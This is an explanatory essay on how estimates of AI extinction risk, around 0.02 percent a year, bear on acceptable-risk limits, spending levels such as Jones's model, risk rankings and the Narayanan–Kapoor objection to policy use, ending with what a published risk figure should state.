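Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on consent. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the danger and volunteer, whereas nobody can opt out of a risk to all of humanity. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly objects that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions.

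The closest precedent comes from the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to MIRI's essay, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million. A risk of 0.02 percent a year exceeds that level within six days, while a risk of 0.0002 percent a year takes eighteen months to reach it.

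None of these limits allows for the benefits of AI. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much extinction risk a planner who cared about human welfare would accept in return for economic growth of 30 percent a year. In one version of their model, the yearly risk rises towards a ceiling as the economy grows. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts a ceiling of 0.009 percent if there is a limit to how much wealth can improve people's lives, and 1.7 percent if there is not. A risk of 0.02 percent is about twice the lower ceiling and roughly an eightieth of the higher one. So whether the benefits justify this risk depends on a disputed assumption about the value of wealth, and a better estimate of the risk would not resolve that dispute.

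A principle from British safety regulation partly avoids the problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, notes that risk assessors usually combine probability with severity, and that the severity of an existential catastrophe can seem infinite. It recommends the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer would then have to adopt any effective safeguard with a reasonable cost, even if nobody knows the exact risk. Whether a cost is reasonable still depends on the size of the risk, but cheap safeguards would qualify at almost any estimate.

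AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on risk. When a model reaches a certain level of skill at, say, hacking, the company adds safeguards. Staff using a threshold know when to act but not how much risk remains afterwards. Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

### How much to spend

American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, a number called the value of a statistical life. It measures how much people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

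At that value, removing a 0.02 percent extinction risk for one year is worth $2,000 to each American, or a little over 2 percent of US output per head (about $85,000). The total for the country is about $680 billion. At the ends of the range, the value per person is $20 and $200,000.

These sums assume that money can remove the whole risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones also considers how well the spending works. His main case assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone at the end of ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year of national output would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

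Under these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Counting as many future people as there are people alive today raises the optimum to 29.5 percent. The yearly risks in the table are converted from the ten-year risks, and the model's results for 0.0002, 0.02 and 2 percent a year come from solving Jones's equation with his main assumptions.

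| Yearly risk | Risk over ten years | Value per American of removing it for a year | Recommended spending, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 percent | 0.002 percent | $20 | 0 |
| 0.02 percent | 0.2 percent | $2,000 | 0 |
| 0.05 percent | 0.5 percent | $5,000 | 8.3 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | $10,000 | 15.8 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 2 percent | $20,000 | 23.2 percent |
| 2 percent | 18 percent | $200,000 | about 45 percent |

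Spending to reduce existential risk becomes worthwhile when the risk reaches about 0.024 percent a year, so an estimate of 0.02 percent is just too low to justify any. A slightly higher estimate would justify some spending, and one ten times higher would justify spending nearly a quarter of the economy.

The effectiveness of spending is also a guess. Jones ran 10 million simulations with ten-year risks between zero and 2 percent and a wide range of other assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of output but was zero in a third of the simulations. He told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

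The recommendations also look too high on Jones's own assumptions, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8 percent of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent is worth only $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The model seems to compare the benefit of ten years of spending with the cost of one. Counting all ten years would raise the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile to about 0.24 percent a year, and lower the recommendation at a risk of 2 percent a year to about 22 percent of output. With or without this correction, recommended spending ranges from nothing to a large part of the economy, so the 0.02 percent figure cannot be used to set a national budget.

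The figure can justify cheaper measures. Even at the bottom of the range, 0.0002 percent a year, removing a tenth of the risk is worth $2 a year to each American, or about $680 million for the country. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for past incidents. A year of this would cost about $180 million, which would be worth paying even at that low estimate if the search removed 3 percent of the risk.

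The figure can support a decision to join an AI safety advisory panel. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains that he joined the panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he should be. He notes that if mathematicians lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. At 0.02 percent a year, that would mean removing the entire risk for five years, so his example assumes a larger risk or an extraordinary success. But even if the risk were only 0.0002 percent a year, reducing it by a thousandth would save about 16 lives a year in expectation, which seems enough to justify attending a few meetings.

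### Ranking risks and tracking progress

Someone deciding whether AI or biological weapons deserve more attention might compare their yearly risks. The tournament's AI experts put extinction from AI at 0.039 percent a year. That is about 280 times the risk from biological terrorism in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law model, but less than twice the risk from engineered pandemics in the 2008 conference survey. The survey covered more kinds of pandemic, which explains part of the difference, but the ranking could easily depend on the choice of method.

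Comparisons are more reliable when the same people answer similar questions about each risk. The tournament's superforecasters thought AI was about 90 times as likely as non-disease natural disasters to cause extinction by 2100. Even if they tend to overestimate every risk, this ranking may still be right.

A yearly series of estimates would have similar problems. If an institute published 0.02 percent this year and 0.015 percent next year, the change could come from safer AI, different wording or a few new panelists. Waiting would not reveal which, because it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to favour a risk of 0.01 percent a year over 0.02 percent by 20 to 1. Agreement between forecasters could also be misleading, because those who know the published medians may start from them, and their estimates could then converge without any new evidence.

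A rise or fall in the estimate cannot show whether a safeguard worked, because finding and repairing a hidden danger can raise the estimate. Direct measurements are much better for this. If rehearsals cut the failure rate of a shutdown procedure from 37.5 to 12.5 percent, twenty drills would produce an average of 7.5 failures before the improvement and 2.5 after it, but nobody could detect the corresponding change in extinction risk.

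AI companies often report marginal risk, meaning how much risk a new model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises them for using inconsistent baselines. If each company compares its new model with the models already on sale, total risk can rise a long way in small steps. Ten releases that each raised the risk by a tenth would multiply it by 2.6.

### Why "only 0.02 percent" is not reassuring

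The 0.02 percent figure cannot support a claim that AI is safe, because the evidence for it is too weak to exclude much higher values. If the risk were 100 times higher, the yearly chance of extinction would be 2 percent, which few people would call safe.

Small risks also add up. If fifty separate technologies each carried an extinction risk of 0.02 percent a year, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total would be about 1 percent a year, or 63 percent over a century.

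A low estimate may also depend on precautions that people would relax if they believed the estimate. A comment under *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of asteroids. If astronomers were certain to find and deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop looking. Similarly, a forecaster might put the risk from AI at 0.02 percent only because they expect governments to regulate AI strictly.

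### The case against using these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that essay in 2024, think that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue from the principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Under this principle, a government that wants to ban the open release of AI models, for example, must be able to justify the probability behind the ban to the people it would disadvantage.

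They then argue that no method can provide this justification. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but AI has no comparable class of past events. Researchers have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no reliable theory for calculating the risk. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because the physics is well understood and thousands of small ones have hit the Earth, whereas the risk from AI depends on future inventions and political decisions.

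The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. In their written reasons, participants speculated about what AI might do and gave no quantitative models.

A good record on other questions does not show that a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate, because scoring barely detects exaggerated ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, the first would score better on average by about one ten-thousandth of a point per forecast, while luck moves individual scores by about a third of a point. If the two forecast different events,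 it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent confident that the better one would be ahead.

Under the same assumptions, the number of forecasts needed falls to roughly 100,000 if both forecast the same events, because much of the luck then affects them equally. The tournament had only 172 questions, so the conclusion still holds in practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to join forecasting communities. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to err on the high side. Other pressures push estimates lower. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus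 can safely bet on survival, because their points won't matter if everyone dies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may also be too low, but they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

Their last objection is that governments might use the numbers to justify any sacrifice. If extinction is almost infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it seems to be reason enough. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

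Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor republished their essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and called the newer estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and both favour forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's economic effects, because these can be checked against what happens.

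The main reply is that a government cannot avoid relying on a probability by refusing to state one. Suppose a restriction would cost $500 per person a year and halve the annual extinction risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, the restriction is worth its cost when the risk is above 0.01 percent a year. A government that accepts these assumptions but rejects the restriction as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

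When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her estimate of a 15 percent chance of doom as techno-optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor responded that this was about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. Their response implies a threshold for optimism near 0.015 percent, though they gave no period for it.

Another commenter under the 2024 essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting development would probably increase the risk. If they are right, even a high estimate would not justify restrictions, but their claim also needs evidence.

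The reply shows that decisions imply probabilities, but it does not make anyone's estimate more reliable. Officials can instead calculate the risk above which a policy is worthwhile, then ask whether they have good reason to believe that the true risk is lower. For the restriction above, that threshold of 0.01 percent is well inside the plausible range, so the estimate alone cannot decide the case. A measure that cost 50 cents per person and halved the risk would be worthwhile if the risk were above 0.00001 percent a year, and almost nobody has evidence strong enough to show that the risk from AI is below that.

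### What a published figure should state

A reader can use a published risk estimate only if its author states the event, the period, the method, the range and the safeguards assumed. The superforecasters' estimate of AI risk in the 2022 tournament comes with most of this information.

| Item | Superforecasters' estimate for AI |
|---|---|
| Event | AI reduces the human population below 5,000 |
| Period | From mid-2022 to 2100 |
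| Method | Median forecast after four stages, with rewards for predicting others' answers |
| Estimate and range | 0.38 percent, or about 0.005 percent a year; the middle half of the forecasts ran from near zero to 1 percent |
| Safeguards assumed | Left to each forecaster |

The definition of the event should include the cause as well as the outcome. Benthall complains that "AI" is too imprecise a name for a hazard, and an estimate for AI systems that escape human control will differ from one that also covers people misusing AI. The description of the period should include whether the author expects the risk to change, since a yearly average can hide a few dangerous years. The range matters because a median of 0.38 percent looks much more certain by itself than beside forecasts close to zero.

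Safeguards are the hardest item to specify. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that anyone can define the risk from AI without safeguards, because companies also make their systems controllable to sell them. An author can avoid this difficulty by listing particular measures, such as monitoring all internal tests, and giving one estimate with them and another without them.

Industrial companies already do something similar. According to MIRI's essay, they report the inherent risk if nobody acts, the proposed measures, and the residual risk after those measures. In the two-safeguard model, the inherent risk is 0.04 percent a year, and monitoring and shutdown reduce it to a residual 0.02 percent. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.
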